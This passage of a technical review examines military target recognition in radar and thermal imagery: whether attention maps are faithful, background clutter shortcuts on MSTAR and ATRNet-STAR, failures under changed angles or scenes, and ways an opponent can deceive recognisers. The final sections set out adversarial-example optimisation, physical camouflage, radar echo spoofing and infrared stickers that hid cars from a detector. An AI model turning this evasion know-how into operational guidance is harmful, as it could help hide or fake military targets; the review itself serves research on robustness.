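One test of whether learned attention weights carry information passes them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to give similar predictions through different attention. On hospital records about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

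Their simplest check, which set all attention weights to the same value, is the most relevant to target recognition. It lowered F1 scores on two sets of news articles by less than one point. They dropped these datasets because attention can't explain much in a network that hardly depends on it. By that standard, MSTAR is also a poor test, since ResNet-18 loses only 0.4 points without CBAM.

Later work on text gives further reasons for caution. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model did. A heat map centred on a tank is plausible whether or not it is faithful. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested whether a language model would obey an instruction not to use a certain word. In difficult cases, the share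 of the model's attention on the mention of that word was almost the same when it failed (1.1%) as when it obeyed (1.2%).

The evidence from photographs is more favourable. Dallain and colleagues showed images to a vision transformer called DINO a few patches at a time, starting where its attention was highest. Accuracy rose much faster than with randomly chosen patches. The regions DINO picked also helped a separate convolutional network more than regions picked by two models of human visual attention. So attention can find the informative parts of an image. But in a dataset with a background shortcut, the ground is also informative, so a network could give high attention to the grass because it does help classify the image.

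### Background tokens that store information

DINO's clean attention maps are unusual. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that its successor, DINOv2, and transformers trained with labels or captions have attention maps with bright spots in plain background areas. In DINOv2, about 2% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens tended to come from patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

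Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to see what the unusual tokens contained. The classifiers identified a token's position in the image 42% of the time for ordinary tokens and 23% for unusual ones. But when they named the car model in a photograph from one token, their accuracy was 10.8% with ordinary tokens and 85.2% with unusual ones. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds patches with little content, discards what they show, and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

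A bright spot on the grass beside a tank in an attention map may therefore mean that the network is using the grass, or that it is storing information about the tank there. Radar networks may show this effect less strongly. In DINOv2 it appeared only in the three largest versions, and speckle makes neighbouring patches of ground in a radar image less alike than patches of plain background in a photograph.

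Darcet and colleagues removed the spots by training the networks with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the spots to a small set of neurons and gets a similar result without retraining, by moving those neurons' output to an added token. According to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), trained registers may not be enough in larger models.

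*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token can take its information from the registers instead of the patches. The map over the patches looks cleaner with registers, but it may no longer show where the evidence came from.

### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct method is to change the image and record what the network does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided MSTAR chips into target, shadow and clutter. They ran trained networks on every combination of these regions, with faint noise in place of the hidden ones, and calculated each region's Shapley value. This measure comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. For three regions it is

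*φ_i* = Σ_S [|*S*|! (2 − |*S*|)! / 3!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v* is the network's score for the correct class and *S* runs over the combinations without region *i*. It equals the average gain from revealing region *i*, taken over all orders in which the three regions could appear. The table gives each region's share of the total.

| Network | Attention module | Parameters | Clutter | Target | Shadow |
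|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | Yes | 2.6 million | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 4.0 million | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | Yes | 6.5 million | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| MVGGNet | No | 16.8 million | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| A-ConvNet | No | 0.3 million | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 23.5 million | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-34 | No | 21.3 million | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
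| ConvNeXt-Tiny | No | 27.8 million | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% |

AM-CNN, a radar network built around attention, has the lowest clutter share, though it is still more than a quarter of the total. The EfficientNets, which contain squeeze-and-excitation blocks, have the next lowest. This ranking supports the claim about attention better than four heat maps do, but the networks with attention are also fairly small, and most of the others are much larger. Li and colleagues list attention among the design features whose effect on clutter needs further study.

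They also found one source of the shortcut. For each chip they compared the average brightness of target and clutter:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(*m*_target / *m*_clutter)

This signal-to-clutter ratio differs between vehicle types in MSTAR, and the differences are nearly the same in the training and test images, so a network can use the ratio as a clue to the class. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter to remove this pattern, the clutter contributed a smaller share to the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used its texture, which rescaling doesn't change. For the four types with the lowest ratios, revealing the target lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct class.

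Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, measured accuracy instead of scores. They took a convolutional network already trained on whole MSTAR chips and blacked out regions of the test images. The table gives results for all ten target types and for three of them: the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier, the ZSU anti-aircraft vehicle and the ZIL truck.

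| Visible regions | All types | BTR-70 | ZSU | ZIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Target and clutter | 65% | 98% | 72% | 74% |
| Target and shadow | 33% | 5% | 99% | 34% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 4% | 97% |
| Target only | 34% | 6% | 99% | 36% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% | 4% | 97% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 4% | 48% |

On average, hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the target, but the effect differed greatly between target types. The network recognised the ZSU from its own echoes but relied mostly on the ground to recognise the BTR-70. It scored 97% on the ZIL from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may answer "ZIL" when it is uncertain. If so, that score is not evidence that it recognises the truck from its surroundings. Five other types scored 4% or less on clutter alone, which would fit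 this explanation.

Blacking out a region also produces an image unlike anything in the training set, so some of the errors may come from the black area itself. Hiding the shadow, which was already dark, caused the smallest loss. Belloni and colleagues propose filling the gaps with realistic clutter in future tests. A study by Geng and colleagues, which Shaya summarises, swapped the clutter in test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This is more convincing evidence that the recogniser relies on the background, because the altered images still showed a vehicle on radar clutter.

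### Training without the vehicle

Shaya avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by hiding the same region during training and testing. On MSTAR, a black square of 96 by 96 pixels covered the vehicle and left a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide. On ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles aren't centred, an 80-pixel square followed each vehicle's labelled box. Shaya trained ConvNeXt and SARATR-X three times on each kind of input. These are the average accuracies:

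| Input | MSTAR, ConvNeXt | MSTAR, SARATR-X | ATRNet-STAR, ConvNeXt | ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | – | 87.3% | – |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The square was the same size on every chip, so it gave no information about the vehicle's size. Its position could have helped identify the vehicle on ATRNet-STAR, but a network given only that position scored 5.2%. The shortcut doesn't require a large pretrained network, since a small convolutional network trained from scratch on MSTAR reached 61.8% from the same 16-pixel frame.

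The ATRNet-STAR result is more surprising, because Liu and colleagues built the dataset partly to avoid MSTAR's link between vehicle and background. The random split in its standard test probably contributes to the result, because the training set can contain the same view as a test image in another polarisation, and a network can match the ground in the two images.

These experiments show that the background is sufficient to separate most of the classes, but not that a network trained on whole chips uses it. The vehicle square alone gave 98.5% on MSTAR, so a network with access to both the vehicle and the background could in principle ignore the background. The evidence that trained networks do use it comes from tests like those of Belloni and Geng, in which the network had learned from whole images.

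SARATR-X scores 5.9 points higher than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR, which, for the same reason, shows that it can extract more information from the background. Shaya writes that SARATR-X also relies more on the background, but this comparison can't establish that.

The experiment also doesn't show whether self-attention is responsible. SARATR-X is a transformer and ConvNeXt isn't, but their pretraining also differed. SARATR-X learned by predicting hidden patches of radar images, while ConvNeXt learned from labelled photographs. Shaya suggests that predicting patches teaches a network the texture of terrain, but says this is untested. SARATR-X had a further advantage on MSTAR because its pretraining images included that dataset. To separate the effect of self-attention from that of pretraining, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a HiViT pretrained only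 on photographs and a ConvNeXt pretrained on radar.

### When the scene changes

A recogniser that relies on the background should fail in a new place, and ATRNet-STAR has an official test for this. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on 19,584 images from the two open scenes and tested them on 77,791 images from the other three.

| Network | All new scenes | City | Factory | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
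| HDANet | 33.6% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| LDSF | 29.7% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 26.3% |
| MS-CVNet | 26.1% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 20.2% |
| VGG16 | 21.6% | 22.7% | 20.5% | 6.8% |
| SARATR-X | 19.5% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 18.0% | 18.9% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 16.5% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 18.1% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| HiViT | 15.8% | 13.9% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| ViT | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.3% | 2.0% |

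The order is very different from that of the standard test, where SARATR-X and ConvNeXt led and HDANet ranked below a plain ResNet-18. HDANet came first here, but its use of attention may not be the reason, because it also learns to mark out the target's area in the image as a second task during training, which teaches it directly where the vehicle is. LDSF and MS-CVNet, in second and third place, use the phase of the radar echo as well as its brightness. The two transformers without radar pretraining came last, so self-attention alone doesn't make a network rely on the target rather than its surroundings.

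HDANet also used clutter, though much less than older methods did, according to a Shapley-based analysis in *IRASNet* (2024), which presents a rival method. Detectors had similar trouble with the new scenes. SARATR-X's average precision as a detector dropped from 95.5% in the standard test to 20.4% in these scenes, where the best detector reached 37.2%.

Liu and colleagues suspected that background clutter was misleading the networks. Shaya tested this by repeating the scene change with parts of the chips hidden. With whole chips, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% in the new scenes. With only the background, it fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% obtained from the position of the vehicle square alone, so almost nothing ConvNeXt had learned about the background helped in the new scenes. When Shaya trained and tested it on only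 the vehicle square, its accuracy in the new scenes was 30.8%, eight points higher than with whole chips, and it improved in all three scenes. The same change raised SARATR-X's accuracy from 16.8% to 26.1%.

The gain from removing the background is the clearest evidence that the shortcut does harm, because a network that ignored the background would have gained nothing. The choice between the two networks matters less, because their ranking depends on how they were trained. ConvNeXt beat SARATR-X by six points in Shaya's experiment but lost to it by three in the official one.

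However, the background accounts for only part of the failure. Even when ConvNeXt was shown only the vehicle square, it fell by 64 points between the old scenes and the new. Some clutter remained in view, because the median vehicle's box fills only about a third of the square. New viewing directions can't be the main cause of the drop. The city images include many that the training images lack, but ConvNeXt did almost as badly on the factory images, which have the same 30-degree steps as the training images.

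The new scenes also change the vehicle's appearance, because buildings and trees weaken its echoes or add their own to them. Even a recogniser that had learned to ignore the ground completely would have to handle these changes.

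## What happens when the viewing angle, sensor or target set changes?

A new scene changes the ground and the vehicle's echoes at the same time. Radar operators also fly at new heights, approach from new directions and replace their equipment, and they may encounter vehicles missing from the training set. These are all distribution shifts, which are differences between a model's training data and the data it processes in use.

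### How the data can change

Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of meeting an image *x* of an object of class *y*. The distribution has shifted if

*P*_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*_use(*x*, *y*)

This probability is the product of *P*(*y*), which is how common a class is, and *P*(*x* | *y*), which is how likely an object of that class is to produce a given image.

If the same objects look different, *P*(*x* | *y*) has changed. A truck keeps the same label when the radar beam points down more steeply, but its bright points appear in different places.

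When the mix of objects changes, *P*(*y*) changes. Suppose a recogniser trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks gives an unclear chip an 80% probability of being a tank. Because the two were equally common in training, the image itself favours a tank by 4 to 1. On a road where trucks outnumber tanks by 20 to 1, the odds of a tank become 4 to 20, and the correct probability is 17%. The network still outputs 80%, because it has no information about the traffic. An engineer who knows the new mix can correct the output with this calculation.

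No such correction exists for objects absent from training. The network has no output for them, so every label it can give is wrong.

### Changing one condition at a time

Liu and colleagues ran four more tests on ATRNet-STAR, each changing one property of the radar or its position. In the band test, models train on images at 9.6 GHz and are tested at 14.6 GHz. In the polarisation test, they train on images made with waves sent and received horizontally and are tested on the other three combinations of horizontal and vertical. In the depression test, they train only on images taken at a depression angle of 15°, and in the azimuth test, only on images taken from directions between 0° and 60°. The table gives accuracy on 40 vehicle types, where random guessing would score 2.5%.

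| Network | Standard | New band | New polarisation | New depression angle | New azimuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 88.4% | 83.1% | 43.1% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 91.7% | 83.8% | 70.5% | 37.2% | 16.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.6% | 83.1% | 71.4% | 33.9% | 14.9% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 79.5% | 63.1% | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| VGG16 | 88.8% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 33.2% | 15.7% |
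| LDSF | 88.2% | 60.9% | 55.1% | 28.3% | 22.5% |
| HiViT | 86.8% | 70.7% | 67.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% |
| MS-CVNet | 80.9% | 63.7% | 49.0% | 21.8% | 19.0% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 30.4% | 29.0% |

SARATR-X lost 7 points when tested on the new band and 12 on the new polarisations, but 57 on the new depression angles and 70 on the new azimuths. The polarisation and depression tests both used 22,000 to 25,000 training images, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

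The polarisation test is easier than it sounds, however, because a network can match the ground in two polarisations of the same view, as it can with the random split in the standard test. Nearly every test image has a training image of the same view in another polarisation, because there are almost exactly three test images for every training image. Switching to a different radar model over different terrain would probably reduce accuracy much more. The benchmark also doesn't yet test a change of resolution.

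LDSF and MS-CVNet, which use the phase of the echo, came second and third when the scene changed but did badly with a new radar band or polarisation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to phase being more sensitive than brightness to the radar's settings. Adding phase to cope with new scenes may therefore make a recogniser more dependent on one sensor.

Scores fell further as the change in depression angle grew. ConvNeXt scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. The pattern is less regular for azimuth. ResNet-34 scored 22.1% and 27.5% in the two 60-degree sectors next to the training range, and 8.5%, 17.4% and 7.9% in the three sectors beyond them. The 17.4% was for vehicles that pointed the opposite way from those in training. A likely reason for the higher score is that a vehicle turned by 180° has much the same rectangular outline.

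Detectors, which must both find and classify each vehicle, followed the same pattern. The best average precision was 95.5% in the standard test, 87.5% with a new band and 75.3% with new polarisations, but 33.5% with new depression angles and 28.7% with new azimuths. At a depression angle of 60°, no detector reached 10%.

### Does self-attention help with new directions?

ViT was the weakest network in the standard test but the best in the azimuth test, where the other two transformers, SARATR-X and HiViT, came second and third. The azimuth ranking fits the idea that self-attention can relate a vehicle's bright points to each other wherever they appear in the chip.

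But a new depression angle also moves the bright points, and in that test ViT and HiViT scored lower than every convolutional network that uses brightness alone. HDANet's attention mechanism did not help with azimuth either, where the network scored about the same as ResNet-34. These results suggest that attention does not make networks tolerant of new geometry in general.

The transformers' lower layers were frozen, which may also explain ViT's lead. When all the training images come from one sixth of the circle, a network that can adjust every layer has more opportunity to fit details that appear only from those directions. Freezing part of ConvNeXt in the same way would test this explanation. Repeated runs would also help, because the benchmark gives only one accuracy per network.

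ViT's first place has little practical value in any case. At 29.0% accuracy, it names about seven vehicles in ten wrongly.

### The distance to the nearest training angle

An organisation that collects training images has to decide which angles to fly. Shaya tested this by holding the amount of data fixed. ConvNeXt trained on every possible selection of one, two or three of the four depression angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and then classified images from the angles left out. These are the results for a single training angle:

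| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

Across all selections, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. These single-angle networks scored 83% to 89% at the angle used for training.

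Adding training angles helped only when a new angle was closer to the test angle than the existing ones. When the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Training on both sides of the test angle made almost no difference. For tests at 45°, training on images from 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy, and training on images from 30° and 60° gave 71.3%. Replacing half of the 30° images with images from 15° lowered accuracy to 63.9%, because it left fewer images from the most useful angle.

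These results show how to divide a fixed number of images among angles, and Shaya notes that more data at every angle might change them. Liu and colleagues' depression test suggests that more data at the wrong angle does little. Their ConvNeXt trained on more than twice as many images from 15° as Shaya's. It did about nine points better at 30° and four points better at 45°, but one point worse at 60°. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training procedures.

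Accuracy also varied widely around the averages, from 37% to 73% at a gap of 15°. The hardest angle to transfer to was 60°. Shaya suggests that shadows, the vehicle's apparent lean towards the radar and its strongest reflectors all change fastest at steep angles. Geometry supports this for the lean but not for the shadow. On flat ground, the top of a vehicle two metres high shifts towards the radar by 0.5 metres at 15°, 1.2 at 30°, 2.0 at 45° and 3.5 at 60°. Its shadow shrinks from 7.5 metres to 3.5, 2.0 and 1.2 over the same angles, so it changes most at shallow angles.

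### When some vehicles are missing at the test angle

A real library of training images may cover most vehicles at most angles but have gaps for a few. Shaya simulated this by giving 30 of the 40 types training images at two angles, including the test angle, and the other ten types images at only one. Every type had 230 images in total. The experiment ran four times with a different group of ten each time, so that each type was limited to one angle once.

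| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the others have them | Missing types' images labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

In the hardest case, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, even though they had the same number of images as before, all from the same angle. The network assigned 89.5% of their images to the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

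According to Shaya, the network learns to use the angle itself as a clue. Every training image taken at 60° shows one of the 30 covered types, so the general look of a 60° image becomes evidence for those types. This biases the network against the types missing at 60°, just as a familiar patch of ground can mislead a network in a new scene.

Users might not notice the problem if they check the network only on the covered types. It scored 68.6% on those types at 60°, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle, so extending the library would seem to have worked. Shaya calls the resulting errors confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and didn't measure confidence.

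The radar's angle is known, so Shaya proposes that the software compare it with the closest angle in each candidate type's training images and pass the decision to an analyst if the gap is large. The check can't help with a vehicle that isn't in the library.

### Forced choice and civilian vehicles

A standard classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with softmax. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise only tanks, howitzers and armoured personnel carriers, and a bus gets scores of −4, −7 and −7. All three scores are low, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the output is "tank" with a probability of 91%. The Lincoln Laboratory system could reject an object that matched none of its templates, but a plain softmax classifier needs an extra rejection step to do so.

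The result for civilians depends on how much of the traffic is civilian. If 95 civilian and five military vehicles pass a recogniser that has only military classes, it reports 100 military vehicles. Only five of those reports can be correct, so its precision is at most 5%.

Adding civilian classes to the training set helps only if military and civilian vehicles have balanced coverage across viewing angles. If the training set shows military vehicles at every angle but civilian ones only at 15°, a bus seen at 60° would tend to get a military label by the mechanism that Shaya describes, because every 60° training image showed a military vehicle. With the opposite gap, military vehicles would tend to get civilian labels. Shaya's 40 vehicle types were all civilian, so the experiment didn't measure either error directly.

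In the public datasets, differences between targets can be mixed up with differences between sensors. Liu and colleagues combined the ten military types from MSTAR with their own 40 civilian types, and SARATR-X scored 85.2% on the combined set. But an American radar took all the military images in the 1990s, and a Chinese drone took all the civilian ones some three decades later. A network can separate the two groups by image style, so this score isn't evidence that SARATR-X could tell an army truck from a civilian one in images from the same radar.

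### Distance, heat and weather

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional detector on thermal images of four vehicles, two military and two civilian, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Mean average precision was 99.6% at those distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres. A vehicle looks only a sixth smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, so size alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The dataset has one recording per vehicle for each distance and time of day, so the test images at the training distances came from the same one-minute videos as the training images. The 3-kilometre test was the first to use new recordings, and its background was also different.

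At 3 kilometres the detector's average precision was 62.2% for the T-72 tank and 16.3% for the pickup truck. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's size and heat make it easier to recognise. Only 28% of the detector's "pickup" reports were correct, so a detector that performs poorly on a civilian class can also give other objects a civilian label.

Heat can make a task harder even without a shift from the training data. For *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) flew a drone over inert landmines in January and May and blended its visible and thermal images. Mean average precision was 50.8% on January afternoons, when the ground was at about 3 °C, and 29.3% at noon in May, when it was at about 34 °C. These figures are averages over 27 models. The same number of models trained only on May images as only on January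 images, so the May images were harder in themselves, probably because the mines stood out less against warm ground. The test used only 20 distinct images for each period, before blending.

The best-controlled evidence on weather comes from computer-rendered scenes. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) rendered city scenes containing a small drone in rain, fog and snow as well as in the original weather, keeping the drone and camera in the same positions. For detectors trained on clear and overcast scenes, heavy and light snow together raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points on average, and fog raised it by 12.7, while the share of false reports barely changed. Rendered snow may differ from real snow, and the simulation left out effects such as water on the lens.

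Attention made little difference in a related test on real thermal images. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compares YOLOv8, which is purely convolutional, with YOLO11, which adds a self-attention block. The training data affected the results more than the network did. Even the best combination missed over 40% of the drones, and misses were more common during thermal crossover, when a drone and its background appear equally warm.

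### Training on simulated radar images

If real images don't cover enough angles, engineers can simulate the missing ones. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) downloaded ordinary 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles and traced simulated radar waves bouncing off them. One graphics card produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes. A convolutional network trained only on simulated images reached 87% on real MSTAR images, compared with about 99% for networks trained on real ones.

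Part of the remaining gap depends on the ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil beside it, so the ground alters the vehicle's own bright points. Hiding the background in a chip doesn't remove this effect. When the simulation left these bounces out, accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9%. With perfectly flat ground it was 79.4%, and with nine kinds of rough ground, each simulated separately, it ranged from 82.3% to 86.4%. Training on all nine together gave 86.5%, so Camus and colleagues didn't need to know in advance which ground to simulate.

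MSTAR can't be used to measure how well target recognition works on varied terrain, because its vehicles stood on similar ground. In a test on simulated images, networks trained on one kind of ground lost an average of 3.7 points when the ground changed. Networks trained on all nine kinds didn't have this loss, but the test surfaces were generated from the same nine statistical descriptions as the training surfaces.

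Earlier work reported nearly 95% accuracy after training on simulated images. Those simulations used detailed knowledge of the exact vehicles in the test, and the images covered only 70 degrees of azimuth. According to Camus and colleagues, the accuracy of the same methods fell to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions. An armed force may not know an opponent's vehicles in such detail, and those vehicles can carry extra fuel tanks or have their turrets turned.

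Similar vehicles remain difficult to tell apart. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, reached 87.9% accuracy by training a network on images from two simulators, but it labelled 20.4% of T-72 tanks as T-62s. Counting the two tanks as one class raised accuracy to 92.1%.

Simulation could fill the gaps in Shaya's partial library, but it could also create a similar problem. If some vehicles have real images at a given angle and others have only simulated ones, the look of a real image may become a clue that favours the first group. Simulating every vehicle at that angle would remove the clue but would lose the accuracy that real images provide.

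## How can an opponent deceive a target recogniser?

An opponent can deliberately cause the kind of data shift that weather, terrain and new equipment cause by accident, and can choose the changes that produce the errors most useful to them. Engineers call this spoofing. The aim may be to hide a real target, change its apparent class, or invent a false one. According to FlightGlobal, the US Department of Defense was already worried in 2020 that adversaries could make its software report nonexistent targets and ignore real ones.

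An opponent can hide a tank from the recogniser so that it survives, or make the recogniser detect a tank that isn't there so that the other side wastes ammunition. An opponent can also make the recogniser assign the wrong class, which may let a tank escape as a bus or draw fire onto a bus labelled as a tank.

### Four points of entry

| Point of entry | What the opponent changes | Example | Access needed |
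|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The vehicle or its surroundings | Camouflage, decoys | The scene itself |
| Signal | What reaches the sensor | False radar echoes | A transmitter within the radar's view |
| Digital image | Pixel values | Adversarial examples | The sensor's computer or data link |
| Training data | Images or labels | Mislabelled vehicles | The data supply, before training |

An opponent will usually find it easiest to change the object itself, because armed forces control their own vehicles and have long experience of camouflaging them. In the Lincoln Laboratory tests, radar camouflage made the system lose three vehicles in ten. An opponent who can alter images inside a weapon's computer could probably disable the weapon instead.

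An opponent can add false echoes to the signal a radar receives. The radar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return. If a transmitter on the ground records the pulse and sends back a copy one microsecond late, the radar registers an object about 150 metres behind the transmitter. Creating a false vehicle in a SAR image is harder, because the copies have to change from pulse to pulse as a real vehicle's echoes would, or the false vehicle blurs.

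A Ukrainian system called Mockingbird also replays signals. According to *Ukrajinci razvili ‘Pticu rugalicu‘, Rusima bi mogla napraviti ozbiljnu štetu* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, it can pick up signals from up to 100 kilometres away and replay them to draw fire away from real equipment. The replayed signals could deceive sensors that locate transmitters, but not a recogniser that works on images.

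### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by optimisation so that a model misreads it. For a recogniser *f*, an image *x* and its correct class *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

max_δ *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The loss *L* measures how wrong the output is, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the recogniser gives "tank" a probability of 90% for a real tank, the loss is 0.11. At 10%, it is 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. The attack keeps those weights fixed and changes the image, within a small limit *ε*, to raise the loss.

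The formula needs only slight changes for other aims. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label. An attacker can also hide a vehicle from a detector by lowering the detector's confidence that an object is present, or create a false detection by raising that confidence for a patch of clutter.

Small changes can have large effects because an image has so many pixels. An MSTAR chip of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384. Suppose a barely visible change to one pixel moves a class score by 0.001, up or down. Random changes to all the pixels mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.13. If the attacker picks the harmful direction for every pixel, the effects add up to about 16. Real networks don't add up pixels this simply, but the same principle explains why optimised changes do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Will Roper, then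 the US Air Force's head of acquisition, told FlightGlobal about a picture that anyone would recognise as an airliner but a leading algorithm labelled a pig.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the network's weights, which are needed to calculate the harmful direction for each pixel. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, observe the outputs and search by trial and error. This is difficult against a weapon, since each trial could mean exposing a vehicle and watching what the weapon does.

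A *transferred* attack needs no access to the real recogniser. The attacker trains a substitute, designs the attack against it, and relies on the two networks having learned similar features. Many researchers class this as a black-box attack. A transferred attack is probably the most realistic option against an opponent's weapons, unless engineers can recover the software from a captured one. FlightGlobal reported that in April 2020 DARPA began asking for ways to disrupt image recognition without the training images or the network's design.

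### From altered pixels to altered objects

An attacker who can't alter the image file has to change the vehicle or the ground around it. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves. A new angle distorts the pattern and hides part of it, and at a greater distance its details merge into single pixels. Paint and ink can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and the sensor's processing may sharpen, blur or compress the image.

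Designers therefore optimise a physical attack over many simulated views at once:

max_Θ (1 / *N*) Σ_n *L*(*f*(*x_n*(Θ)), *y*)

Here Θ describes the physical change, and *x_n*(Θ) is the image it would produce in the *n*th view. The views can differ in angle, distance and background. A change that works from only one direction usually scores poorly on this average.

Physical tests in visible light often use stand-ins for real vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) evaluates a car's camouflage in simulation from 1,440 directions, using eight elevation angles at every two degrees around the car. Its real-world test uses printed patterns on 1:24 scale models.

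*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected images of camouflaged vehicles onto 3D-printed scenes and photographed the result with a phone. The detector missed every camouflaged vehicle, for both kinds of camouflage and both image collections, so the patterns still worked after being projected and photographed. But there were few samples, and the phone stood close to the projector's line of sight to limit distortion, so the experiment hardly tested changes in viewing angle. It also didn't test paint on a full-sized vehicle outdoors.

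Practical limits weaken these attacks as well. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that textures with no practical constraints fooled detectors well, while textures that would be easier to apply to a vehicle worked less well. Changing only the vehicle's shape had less effect than changing its texture, but changing both worked nearly as well as the unconstrained textures.

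### Hiding real cars from an infrared detector

The infrared evidence is stronger because it includes full-sized cars. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed stickers that give off less heat radiation than the car's surface, so they appear as dark shapes in a thermal image. The team photographed a car with its engine running and built a 3D thermal model of it. They then optimised the sticker shapes over many simulated angles and distances, adding random errors in cutting, placement and temperature so that the stickers would tolerate such errors in practice.

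The stickers were tested on two real cars of the same model against a Faster R-CNN detector further trained on infrared street scenes. The detector missed the cars in 91.49% of cases with the designed stickers, 6.21% with randomly shaped stickers and 0.66% with none. The random stickers served as a control, and their low rate shows that covering parts of the car wasn't enough to hide it.

The stickers also seemed to fool other detectors. On rendered images of the car, six detectors not used to design the stickers missed it 73% to 96% of the time. But some of these detectors were unreliable even without the stickers. YOLOv3 missed 87% of the cars with designed stickers, but also 25% of those with none.

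These results don't show that the same method would hide a tank from a military sensor. Zhu and colleagues designed the stickers for one car model with a running engine, and a vehicle's heat pattern changes as it warms up and cools down. They also counted a car as hidden whenever the detector's confidence was below 60%. With a lower threshold, the detector might have found more of the cars but also raised more false alarms.

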